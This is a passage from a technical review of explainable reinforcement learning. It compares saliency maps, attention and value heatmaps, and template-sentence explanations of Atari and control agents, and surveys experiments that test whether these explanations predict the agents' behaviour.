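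Puri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. SARFA only removes features, so it can't show that an empty square matters, as empty squares often do in chess. Some removals create impossible positions, such as a game of Pong without a paddle. SARFA also tests each feature separately. If two ghosts block the same corridor and either alone would turn Ms. Pac-Man back, hiding one at a time changes nothing, and the map highlights neither.

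### Learned masks and object totals

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, try to capture such joint effects by training a second network, VisionMask, to draw the map. It takes in a frame *s* and outputs a mask *mᵢ* for each action *i*, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The program then keeps the pixels with high numbers and replaces the rest with a reference image *r*:

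$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

The agent stays fixed while VisionMask trains. Training rewards masks that meet three conditions. First, the pixels kept for the chosen action should be enough to make the agent choose it again, and the masks for other actions should make the agent less likely to choose it. Second, the discarded pixels alone should leave the agent with no preference among actions. Third, the mask should be close to a size the designer sets.

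Once trained, VisionMask needs one run per frame instead of hundreds, and it also produces maps for actions the agent rejected. But each agent needs its own VisionMask, and the maps are predictions by another network that nobody can interpret.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine pixel scores into a score for each object, such as the ball or the paddle. They compute the pixel scores mainly with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the network's output among the units of the layer before, and so on back to the pixels, while keeping the total constant. They then add up the scores of the pixels in each object and average these totals over 50 frames.

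The result is a short list of numbers per agent, which the study recalculates on the same frames throughout training, so any change in the numbers must come from the network's weights. This turns a local explanation into something closer to a global one. Because there is no known correct map and different methods can produce different heatmaps, the study repeats its main results with gradient and perturbation maps.

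### Attention maps

The methods so far can be applied to a finished agent, but an attention map requires a network with a suitable component built in. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes such a network for Atari games.

The first layers turn the screen into a coarse grid. Each cell (*i*, *j*) holds two lists of numbers, a *key* **K** and a *value* **V** (unrelated to the value of a state). The part of the network that chooses actions sends out a *query* **q**, another list of numbers. The network multiplies the query with each key to get a matching score, and a softmax over the grid turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

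$$\tilde{A}_{i,j} = \sum_l q_l K_{i,j,l} \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{\tilde{A}_{i,j}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{\tilde{A}_{i',j'}}}$$

The weights *A* are the attention map. The network uses them to combine the values from all the cells into a single list, the *answer*:

$$a_c = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j} V_{i,j,c}$$

If three cells have matching scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first cell supplies most of the answer. All visual information must pass through this weighted sum before it reaches the part that chooses an action. Cells with a weight near zero contribute almost nothing, so a map of these weights is more directly connected to the computation than a map drawn afterwards.

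Attention maps can also highlight empty parts of the screen. In Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues observed bright spots on either side of the player's ship. When a bullet crossed one of these spots, the ship moved away. A method that only hides objects would have none to hide there.

A weight shows how much of a cell's content enters the sum, but not what that content is or how the rest of the network uses it. Each cell also contains information from its surroundings and from earlier frames. The network sends four queries at a time, so there are four maps for every frame. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

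### Value heatmaps

A value heatmap, like the earlier one of the taxi's grid, colours each place by the reward the agent expects there. To make one, a program puts the agent at each position in turn, keeps everything else in the state fixed, and records the highest Q-value:

$$H(x,y) = \max_a Q(s_{x,y},a)$$

Here *s*ₓ,ᵧ is the current state with the agent moved to position (*x*, *y*). The taxi game needs 25 such queries. The colour shows the output itself rather than a change in it, so no subtraction is needed.

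Value heatmaps and saliency maps are easy to confuse when overlaid on the same game screen. Suppose the taxi's grid had a pothole with a heavy penalty. A saliency map could be bright over the pothole because hiding it would change the Q-values. A value heatmap would be dark there because the agent expects less reward, but it would not show which part of the input lowered that expectation.

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, address this by giving each source of reward its own map. Alongside the agent, they train an *influence predictor* for each source *c*, such as a goal or a flight of stairs:

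$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

This calculation resembles the usual one for a Q-value, except that it counts rewards from only one source and ignores their sign. In the grid example, the penalty map is bright near the harmful squares, the goal map is bright near the goal, and the agent's own value heatmap looks like the goal map minus the penalty map. Because the formula takes a maximum, the penalty map shows how much penalty an agent could collect if it sought it out. The map therefore measures how close the danger is, not how much harm the real agent expects.

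Users read the comparison in words, for example that the upward route risks a fall on the stairs and the downward route is safer. These sentences come from the same numbers as the heatmaps.

Making a value heatmap also involves choosing which parts of the state to show and which action to assume. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience* (2022) includes a task in which the state consists of location and velocity, but its map covers only location. *DRL-Based Trajectory Tracking for Motion-Related Modules in Autonomous Driving* (2023) shows two maps of the positions around a vehicle's target point. One assumes the vehicle's current action everywhere, and the other uses a new action the policy selects at each position, which gives consistently higher values.

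A heatmap's axes can represent actions instead of places. *RL-LABEL* (2023), which concerns moving text labels in augmented reality, divides a label's possible moves into a 30-by-30 grid and colours each move by its expected reward.

### Choices without an agreed rule

Even after choosing a family of maps, a designer has to settle several details:

| Choice | Common options | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
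| How to hide part of the input | Blur, black, grey, background colour | Whether the edit removes information or adds a new shape |
| What to hide | Patch of pixels, whole object | Soft spots anywhere on the screen, or sharp outlines of known objects only |
| Which output to measure | All actions, the chosen action, the state's value | Whether things that affect every action light up |
| Scaling | Each frame separately, or all frames together | Whether a weak effect looks weak |
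| Colour | One colour, two colours, brightness | Whether a viewer can tell outputs, or positive and negative effects, apart |
| Time | One frame, a video, an average | Whether changes during play are visible |

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, show how much the choice of output affects a heatmap. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score display, while all the other methods they tested regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but gives little help in choosing which way to move. Viewers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the agent uses the score, depending on which map they saw.

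The colour used for hiding also has a large effect. Huber and colleagues covered a whole frame, uncovered its pixels in a map's order of importance, and measured how quickly the agent's Q-value recovered. For Pac-Man, maps made with black squares scored 3.08 when the cover was black, against 0.53 for random maps. When the cover was random noise, they scored 0.54, worse than the 0.85 for random maps. Maps made with grey squares showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.98 with noise and about the same as random maps with black. Each map therefore reflects the agent's sensitivity to one type of edit. Atrey and colleagues, who question whether saliency maps can support claims about behaviour, note that such edits produce images the game would not generate.

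Scaling each frame's scores to fill the full range of brightness can make a faint pattern look strong. The advantage map for Enduro is informative partly because it is so faint on an open road. With this scaling, it would look as intense as the map for a frame with a car ahead. Using one scale for all the frames avoids this, but one extreme frame can then make the others look blank.

Colour and brightness mean different things in different papers. Wang, Schaul and colleagues use red for both value and advantage, whereas Greydanus and colleagues use it only for the critic. In *RL-LABEL*, brightness means a high expected reward, while in most saliency maps it means a strong influence in either direction.

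A heatmap of a single frame can also mislead, because the highlighted areas can change as the game goes on. In a video of Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, Greydanus and colleagues found the critic's map fairly inactive at one moment. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for the next 70 frames.

Attention maps need a drawing method too, because their grid is coarser than the screen. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed nine earlier papers on agents with built-in maps and found five drawing methods, from showing the raw grid to tracing gradients back to the pixels. Two of the nine papers didn't describe their method precisely. Nikulin and colleagues added another method, which colours the whole area of the screen that feeds into each cell, as a compromise between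 smooth enlargement and very noisy gradients.

Huber and colleagues report that researchers often adjust the settings of perturbation maps by hand until the result looks reasonable, which favours maps that match the researcher's expectations. They instead had a computer try 4,918 combinations of settings, but found no method that did well with both types of cover and for both state value and action choice.

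## What surveys of the literature show about scattered methods

Researchers disagree about how to classify explanations as well as how to draw them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (Saulières, 2026) finds no consensus on a classification and proposes a new one. Cheng, Yu and Xing use a different one in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as do Milani and colleagues. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, which reviews 189 studies and ten earlier surveys, adds another.

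### Where the surveys put sentences and heatmaps

Saulières sorts methods first by what they explain (the policy, a sequence of actions or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Cheng and colleagues sort them into four groups: features of the input, important moments in a game, training data, and models that people can read directly. Both schemes sort mainly by content, so explanations that look alike can end up in different groups.

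Saulières's survey has no heading for template sentences, so they are scattered across several categories and the survey's totals don't show how common they are. Saulières puts Hayes and Shah's sentences with explanations of policies, Khan and colleagues' with the expected outcomes of an action, and Elizalde and colleagues' texts for power-plant operators under important features. The scouting robot's sentences are in a group of four works that combine features with outcomes. Milani and colleagues have a heading for natural language, but it covers only explanations of single actions. They include Hayes and Shah there, although "When do you drop off?" is a question about the whole policy.

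Saliency maps are easier to count. Saulières lists 54 works that explain an action by the importance of features, and 32 of them use saliency maps: 15 with attention, 10 with perturbation and 7 with gradients. Saulières calls the approach "fashionable" and doesn't try to cover it exhaustively, so the true number is higher. The headings still mix content with presentation. "Saliency maps" names a kind of picture, while the next heading covers SHAP and LIME, two ways of calculating scores, so SHAP scores drawn over a game screen would fit under both.

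### Claims that rest on saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues looked at what researchers conclude from these maps. They found 90 papers citing the work that introduced any of the four families of map. Eleven of these used maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, making 46 such claims in total. Six of the eleven had appeared at the leading conferences ICML, NeurIPS or AAAI.

| | Gradient maps | Perturbation maps | Object maps | Attention maps | All maps |
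|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
| Claims that explain behaviour | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Claims with further experimental support | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

In all 46 claims, researchers interpret the bright areas as the things the agent is focusing on. In 40 of them, they also explain what the agent does. They came up with some of these explanations before checking them against a map, and came up with others to fit a map they had already seen.

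One claim of the second kind concerns the racing game Enduro. Researchers said, based on the map, that the agent recognizes dawn from the light grey sky and orange mountains, and gets ready early for the next race. This may be true, and they could test it by changing the colours and seeing whether the agent still gets ready, but the paper reports no such test.

Other claims are hard to test. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and shoots enemies. One paper reports that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood. Evidence could disprove a narrower claim, such as that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies. Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state which objects are bright on the heatmap, what the agent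 has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

The three claims with further support come from two papers, and all concern weaknesses in the agents. Researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they put an extra pellet next to a path it had taken during training. The agent left the pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders, researchers turned a triangular formation of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, which no longer worked. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Further games showed that it died mainly from suffocation.

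One paper, by Yang and colleagues, made 17 of the 46 claims and tested none of them. Without it, only 3 of the remaining 29 claims would have further support, so the low rate doesn't depend on that paper. The sample covers work only up to 2019, almost all of it on Atari games, and leaves out several kinds of map that work with only one network design. The other 43 claims were not tested, but they may still be true. Atrey and colleagues examined how far such claims can be trusted by altering the games and observing how the maps and the agents responded.

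### How often researchers test explanations on people

Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers. They took the 49 as a representative sample from 92 published papers on single agents in which the authors named explainability or interpretability as a goal.

Saulières collected 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning from 12 earlier surveys and other papers. Of these, 55 include a user study. The survey also reports 55 works that compare their explanations with those of another method.

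The share of papers with user studies is 24% in one survey and 23% in the other. The two figures aren't independent, because Saulières drew on Milani and colleagues' survey. They also can't show whether user studies have become more common, since the larger collection includes the older papers.

These counts are weak evidence of whether explanations work. A paper counts as having a user study however well its participants did, and whether they had to predict the agent's actions or only give their opinion of a picture. Milani and colleagues criticize some of the studies as incomplete because finding out whether people *believe* an explanation is useful isn't enough. An untested explanation may also still be good. The 32 papers with saliency maps are evidence that the maps are popular with researchers, but they don't show whether readers learn anything from them.

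Some of the papers without user studies may not need one. Cheng and colleagues describe methods that find the critical moments in an agent's games and then retrain the agent from those moments. No person has to read the explanation, and the agent's score shows whether it helped. Saulières, however, holds that every method should have at least one user study, because people use the explanations. That is reasonable for sentences and heatmaps, which are useful only if a person reads them.

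### The case for objective measures

Cheng and colleagues classify user studies as "qualitative" evaluation, such as Greydanus and colleagues' survey of 31 students who watched videos of saliency maps. They classify tests of fidelity and improvements in the agent's own performance as "quantitative" evaluation. Researchers test fidelity by removing the supposedly important inputs and measuring how much worse the agent plays. A study that counts how many of an agent's actions people predict correctly doesn't clearly fit either category.

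Gyevnar and Towers want more studies of that kind. They argue that researchers prefer to measure fidelity and performance, and that those who do recruit participants usually ask for their opinions. Ratings may vary with the wording of a question and the background of the people answering it, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Researchers also tend to reuse existing questionnaires without grounding in survey design, which can bias the results. They often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing it on its intended audience or for its intended purpose.

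They want to measure *actionability* instead, which they define as an explanation's ability "to affect or change human behaviour". Taken literally, this definition would include an explanation that made people behave worse. Most of their proposed measures avoid this problem by scoring people's answers or the result of a task.

The right measure depends on what the explanation is for. A developer debugging an agent needs to know what would make it act differently, so researchers can ask participants which change to a state would alter its action. For teamwork, researchers can count how often a person and an agent get in each other's way or try to do the same job. They can also record how long people take, although Gyevnar and Towers warn that these times are noisy and don't necessarily reflect how effective an explanation is.

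Objective measures also have drawbacks. One proposal is to ask participants what an agent is trying to achieve over its next few actions. But there is no agreed definition of such a subgoal, so researchers may have to label the correct answers by hand. An explanation can also reveal the answer, as it can in tests of predicting the next action. If participants have to find a changed state in which the agent would act differently, and the explanation already shows one, they can copy it.

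Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, because people's preferences may affect adoption and because researchers can compare each participant's confidence with their accuracy. This comparison matters because ratings often don't reflect accuracy, and people who are confident but wrong about an agent may be worse off than people who never saw an explanation.

The paper makes an argument about method and illustrates it with an invented grid game of farmers, soldiers and skeletons. It doesn't count how many studies rely on ratings alone or report an experiment comparing the two kinds of measure.

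### Why presentations have developed piecemeal

Researchers have no common test for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents. Milani and colleagues note that researchers try out explanations on anything from simple control tasks to games and real healthcare data. According to Gyevnar and Towers, papers can't be compared without standard benchmarks, even when researchers use objective measures.

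Studies need more than a shared environment to be comparable. Most work on saliency maps uses the same collection of Atari games, but researchers still hide, scale and colour things differently. They also need to ask participants the same question and score the answers in the same way. Milani and colleagues propose two kinds of benchmark. One would compare explanations of a single type, such as decision trees, in standard environments, ideally ones where the right answer is known. The other would allow any type of explanation for a given task and score it on measures such as how well people can predict what the agent will do, so it is the only one of the two that could compare a sentence with a heatmap.

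Saulières describes a more recent benchmark, by Xiong and colleagues, for methods that score the importance of features. It provides environments, ready-made methods and measures of fidelity, stability and computing time. None of these measures involves a reader, so the benchmark would rate a heatmap and a sentence equally if both presented the same scores.

Saliency maps came from image classification. Milani and colleagues explain that the borrowed methods treat the agent's state as the image and its action as the label. Saulières suspects that the influence of classifiers is also why so few works, only 13, explain a sequence of actions. An image classifier gives one answer per picture, whereas an agent's choices affect what it sees next. Atrey and colleagues point out that researchers use the maps to draw conclusions about behaviour over many frames.

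That borrowing explains why there are so many saliency maps, but not why they differ so much, since borrowing a single method could have made them more uniform. One likely reason, though this is an inference, is that researchers borrowed several methods at different times, including gradients, grey masks and SHAP, each with its own way of drawing the result.

**Templates depend partly on the task.** The surveys give examples of this but don't name it as a cause of fragmentation. Saulières describes a method that represents an agent's policy as a graph and answers three questions modelled on Hayes and Shah's. Its designers could reuse the questions but had to write new predicates by hand for their environment. Khan and colleagues' templates, by contrast, are generic.

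Some evidence suggests that the display is an afterthought, though no survey says so outright. Saulières lists better user interfaces among the field's needs, describes the interfaces in user studies as "more or less basic", and considers an interface as important as the method behind it. Nikulin and colleagues also came across vague descriptions of drawing methods in papers on attention maps. But Saulières names five works that do offer a visual toolkit, including Mishra and colleagues' PolicyExplainer, whose main contribution is its interface.

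Cheng and colleagues treat presentation as a choice to make separately for each system. They advise designers to run pilot tests and use people's reactions to choose among visual overlays, text and examples. This is sensible advice for someone building a product, but it means that what one team learns about its users may never reach the next team.

**Content and presentation change together.** This reason is also an inference, since it doesn't appear in any of the surveys. Cheng and colleagues' main recommendation for non-experts, for example, changes both at once. They observe that highlighted features mean little to someone who doesn't know the game, and that a series of important moments leaves viewers to work out the strategy themselves. They therefore want future systems to describe the agent's goals and strategy in a written narrative, perhaps using models that handle both images and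 language.

Such a narrative would replace a picture with text and a ranking of inputs with an account of a strategy. If it succeeded, a designer building on it wouldn't know which of the two changes to keep.

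## Experiments that test explanations against the agent itself

An explanation implies predictions about the agent. If the taxi moves south because the passenger is waiting to the south, it should change direction when the passenger is waiting to the east instead, and it should still move south if only the color of the walls changes. Researchers can check both predictions on a computer without human participants, which tests the explanation's content but not its presentation.

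### Turning a heatmap into a prediction

A bright patch on a saliency map predicts little until someone interprets it. Atrey and colleagues therefore write each interpretation as a claim that links the bright objects to something the agent has learned and to the resulting behaviour, a form they also recommend to other researchers. They then change the game and check whether the bright patches stay on those objects.

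It matters which of three kinds of change an experiment makes. A *distortion*, as Atrey and colleagues call it, alters pixels but leaves the game unchanged, as a blur does. A *semantics-preserving* change alters the game but keeps the idea being tested. For example, mirroring a wall of bricks keeps the gap in it. A *fat-hand* change alters both the game and the idea. Teleporting the player, for example, also changes its distance from everything else.

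The researchers made semantics-preserving changes with Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games that lets them set each part of the game's state and then draws the screen from it. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, a standard method that trains an actor and a critic together. They drew gradient, perturbation and object maps for every altered game.

### Three case studies

#### The tunnel in Breakout

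A Breakout player who knocks a tunnel through the wall of bricks can send the ball above it, where the ball destroys many bricks on its own. Researchers saw the tunnel highlighted on saliency maps and inferred that agents aim at it. If agents do aim at the tunnel, it should be about equally bright on the maps wherever it is.

Atrey and colleagues slid the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The tunnel became dimmer on the heatmap when they moved the pattern left and brighter when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the original brightness did not return. The tunnel also lost its original brightness when they mirrored the bricks alone, or the bricks, ball and paddle together. The full mirror image is the most informative case because it keeps all three in the same positions relative to one another.

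They conclude that the brightness depends heavily on location, so when it appears alongside a tunnel, that doesn't show that the tunnel caused it. The agent may still aim at some tunnels. It could have learned to do so on only one side of the screen, and the experiment measured brightness rather than where the ball went.

#### The score display in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. On the maps, the score display was often as bright as the player's own figure. The game is deterministic, so a given score could tell the agent how far along a memorized route it is. To test whether the agent uses the score as a guide, Atrey and colleagues displayed false scores in four ways:

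| False score | Correlation between changes in reward and in the display's brightness (object maps) |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random number from 1 to 200, renewed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Countdown from 3,000, by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 |

All four changed how much reward the agent collected in the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. But the map's brightness changed over time in nearly the same way as in the normal game, so a viewer could not have worked out the agent's different behaviour from the map.

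Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Atrey and colleagues describe only one of the four correlations as statistically significant, although their appendix lists three. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since a very weak correlation can be significant over 1,000 steps.

The map correctly highlighted the score display, since altering the display did affect the agent. But the map could not show how the agent used the score.

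#### The enemies in Amidar

Enemies seemed to light up on the heatmaps when they came near the player, which suggested that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and brightness of five enemies over 1,000 frames. On the object maps, distance and brightness were significantly correlated for only two enemies. One was brighter when close to the player (a correlation of −0.275) and the other when far away (0.119). The researchers then moved bright enemies closer to the player or further away. After this change, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

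In the perturbation maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when close, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four of them and shrank to −0.13 for the fifth. Viewers of these maps may have noticed a real pattern, but distance was not its main cause.

### Exploring or explaining

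Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" that can suggest ideas about an agent, but each idea needs an experiment before it counts as an explanation. Few of the published claims they reviewed had experimental support. Recorded play is sometimes enough to reject an idea, as with the object maps of the enemies, but researchers have to intervene to confirm one.

Their own evidence comes from only one training method and two deterministic games. They also warn that repeated changes would not work well with agents that have a memory, because earlier changes could affect later decisions.

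Huber and colleagues object that a failed prediction doesn't show whether the map misrepresents the agent or the viewer misread an accurate map. In Breakout, the agent might really have been reacting to that part of the screen, in which case only the interpretation about tunnels was wrong. This is a fair objection to blaming the maps, but it doesn't support the published claims, because those rest on viewers' interpretations.

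Better-targeted maps might remove one source of error. Puri and colleagues developed SARFA in parallel and presented it at the same 2020 conference. It plays down features unrelated to the chosen action. They checked its stability on 100 chess puzzles by removing a random piece that experts considered unimportant, and separately one that SARFA rated unimportant. The maps' agreement with the experts stayed at 0.92 both times, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

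The Breakout maps lacked this kind of stability. But agreement with experts is not evidence about the chess engine itself.

### Checks that need no story about the agent

Huber and colleagues wanted tests that don't require anyone to interpret a heatmap. One is a *sanity check* that Adebayo and colleagues had devised for image classifiers. The researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compare each new heatmap with the original. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the agent learned.

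The check covered five perturbation methods, using 1,000 frames from each of four Atari games. Most passed. The main exception was the blur method by Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer most directly affects the agent's choice.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up changes across all actions, made the maps depend far more on the learned weights. The fault was therefore in the scoring formula, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of maps that mix all the actions.

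Passing a sanity check shows that a map depends on the agent, but not that it highlights the right pixels. To test that, the benchmark uses the uncovering test described earlier, in which the agent's output should recover quickly as the pixels marked as important reappear. Scores depended heavily on the cover in the other games, as they did in Pac-Man. With a black cover in the game Frostbite, maps made with black squares scored 5.65 for the Q-value, against 0.51 for random maps. SARFA scored 1.22 for the choice of action, against 0.16.

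When the cover was random noise, random maps narrowly beat all seven tuned versions of the five methods on the choice of action in both Frostbite and Space Invaders. SARFA beat random maps under noise only after the researchers switched it from black circles to blurring.

Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can answer the general question of which part of the screen mattered most, but that each can answer a narrower one. In Pac-Man, for example, SARFA with black circles shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action, because the circles match the background and make objects disappear. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to choose a question first and then a map that can answer it. Their conclusion partly defends saliency maps, since it attributes some of the maps' failures to viewers who expect more than the calculation provides.

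### Attention measured during training

Beylier and colleagues agree with Atrey and colleagues that a heatmap alone can't establish whether an agent uses an object. In response, they combine their totals for each object with tests of behaviour.

Ten agents were trained to play Breakout with each of four methods. Early on, all the agents shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play had noticeably improved. By the end of training, DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a store of past experience, had about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn from recent play.

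This implies that changing the bricks should harm the first pair more. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and part of the wall, which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is good evidence for the maps, because they correctly indicated which agents would fail and the experiment included a control. Game scores could not have indicated this, since QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO.

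The researchers also varied the size of the store of past experience to look for the cause. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small stores to about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small stores also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker, so something else probably contributes to its dependence on bricks.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned nothing for hitting the second ball, while others earned a point each time. Each agent faced 100 trials in which it had to choose between the balls. Agents most often chose the ball they had attended to more, even when the balls' colours were swapped. Agents that earned nothing for hitting the second ball still sometimes chased it, as expected from their earlier attention to it.

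The third experiment is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press the button that matched a coloured screen, and the agent controlling it relied more on the sensed position of the arm's joints than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agent had memorized where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that moved by 10 cm, and these agents paid more attention to the buttons. That fits the suspicion, but the experiment does not show how agents trained with fixed buttons would react to moving ones. The new agents also scored much worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for the original training.

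The method needs a list of objects in advance, and relations such as distance or speed are hard to include, so it could not easily have shown whether the Amidar agent attends to nearby enemies. The predictions that succeeded were simpler, namely that an agent depends on the bricks or prefers a certain ball. Both sides of the dispute now recommend much the same procedure of deriving a prediction from the map and then testing it.

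### Running sentences as a policy

Text allows a different test, because a computer can follow a sentence that links conditions to actions. Terra and colleagues turn template explanations into rules and use those rules instead of the agent to choose actions. They run the test on CartPole, MountainCar, LunarLander and a simulated mobile network with seven base stations and 10,000 users. In the network, the agent tilts an antenna up or down by one degree, or leaves it alone, to improve signal coverage and quality.

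Their program builds its sentences from a log of at least 10,000 steps:

1. It converts each measurement into a level, such as "low" or "high". There can be up to seven levels per measurement.
2. For each action, it groups similar logged states with *k-means*, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Within each group, it keeps the most frequent combinations of levels until they cover a set share of the group, usually 70%.
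4. It keeps only the levels that all the remaining combinations have in common. These form one condition.
5. It joins the conditions with "or" and puts them into a template.

Because clustering replaces the Quine-McCluskey step, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of predicates, and every action gets some explanation.

The frequency filter can add a condition that has no effect on the agent's choice, because the condition is usually true when the agent acts. Suppose one group contains 100 drop-offs from the taxi game, 95 with plenty of fuel and 5 with little, and the fuel level makes no difference to the taxi's choice. The 95 exceed the 70% share, so the program discards the other five and the sentence becomes "I drop off when I am carrying a passenger, I am at the destination and my fuel is not low."

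#### From sentences to rules

To turn a sentence into rules, the program gives every condition a weight. Terra and colleagues tried four formulas, and the most accurate one was:

$$w = \frac{N_{ca}}{N_c}$$

*N*꜀ is the number of logged states that fit the condition, and *N*꜀ₐ is the number of those in which the agent took the action. A player that follows the rules adds up the weights of all matching conditions for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. If a state fits no condition, the player uses the nearest condition.

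The taxi's uninformative answer about pick-ups is true of every pick-up, but it could still fail when tested as a policy. Suppose 200 logged states fit "I am not carrying a passenger and I am not at the destination", and the taxi picked up in 40 of them but moved south in 60. Picking up gets a weight of 0.2 and moving south gets 0.3. Rules based on this condition alone would never pick anyone up, because moving south has the higher weight.

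Terra and colleagues count the conditions and the duplicates (conditions that appear under more than one action), and measure the share of logged states that no condition covers. They also compare the rules with the log using two measures of fidelity. Accuracy is the share of states in which the rules choose the agent's action. F1 also penalizes false alarms and misses for each action, so rules can't score well by handling only the common actions. To get a task score, they use the rules to choose actions for ten episodes.

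### Results for each task

The table gives averages over several settings, with two levels per measurement. It has no results for Hayes and Shah's method on CartPole and MountainCar, which the method could not explain.

| | CartPole, clustering | MountainCar, clustering | LunarLander, Hayes and Shah | LunarLander, clustering | Antennas, Hayes and Shah | Antennas, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
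| Conditions | 13.6 | 7.6 | 56.9 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Duplicates | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| States not covered | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0% | 17.2% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy | 73.2% | 75.1% | 42.8% | 41.4% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| F1 | 72.3% | 54.0% | 35.1% | 28.9% | 60.2% | 52.4% |
| Task score | 17.4 | −83.3 | −69.2 | −35.2 | – | – |

Each task score is a percentage of the largest absolute score for that task. In MountainCar, −100 means the car never reaches the top.

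Clustering shortened the LunarLander explanation by more than half, but Hayes and Shah's method had a higher F1 score wherever it produced an explanation. On LunarLander, a reader who took either method's explanation literally would predict the wrong action more than half the time, and following either method's rules lost points on average.

Placing the thresholds where they best separate the agent's actions, instead of at each measurement's median, raised accuracy from 34% to 49% on LunarLander and from 67% to 78% on the antennas. Using five levels instead of two raised average F1 across the four tasks from 59% to 75%, while the number of conditions grew from about 15 to 20. Without the frequency filter, the program kept every logged state and F1 fell from 54% to 43%, because a single unusual state can remove a useful level from a condition.

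With five levels, the MountainCar rules matched the agent in 92% of states and averaged a score of −69, so they reached the top in some episodes. Two procedures adjust the thresholds, one to reduce duplicates and the other to raise F1. Both improved the score to about −63.

#### Fidelity and performance

Rules that imitate an agent more closely don't necessarily do its job better. Terra and colleagues ran the antenna rules for 20 steps, with a maximum reward of 1 per step:

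| Policy | Accuracy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 11.08 |
| Hayes and Shah's method | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Clustering, two levels, fewer duplicates | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Clustering, six levels, higher F1 | 80.2% | 10.10 |

The least accurate rules earned 98% of the agent's reward, while the most accurate earned 91%. In MountainCar, adding a sixth level barely changed F1 but lowered the task score from −69 to −82. Accuracy counts every state equally, but a few mistakes at critical moments can decide an episode, which is how Terra and colleagues explain the poor scores on CartPole and LunarLander. Reward is therefore the relevant measure for an operator who wants to replace the agent with readable rules, and fidelity for one who wants to understand it.

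Averages can also hide an action that the rules describe badly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that avoid this problem for logical rules. *Activation rate* shows how well the rules for each action match the agent's behaviour, and *feature coverage* shows how much each predicate contributes. Two further measures give the distance between sets of rules, in wording and in meaning, so they can be used to follow one agent through training or to compare several agents. Veronese and colleagues justify such measures partly by saying that the field relies mostly on user studies, but Saulières, like Milani and colleagues, found user studies in less than a quarter of papers.

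High fidelity also doesn't show that the rules name the right causes. The taxi rule about fuel would directly reproduce 95 of the 100 drop-offs in that group. To expose the mistake, someone would have to lower the fuel and see whether the taxi behaves differently, much as Atrey and colleagues changed the score in Amidar. Terra and colleagues compare the rules with logged behaviour and use the rules to play, but do not test the original agent this way.

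#### Language models as writers

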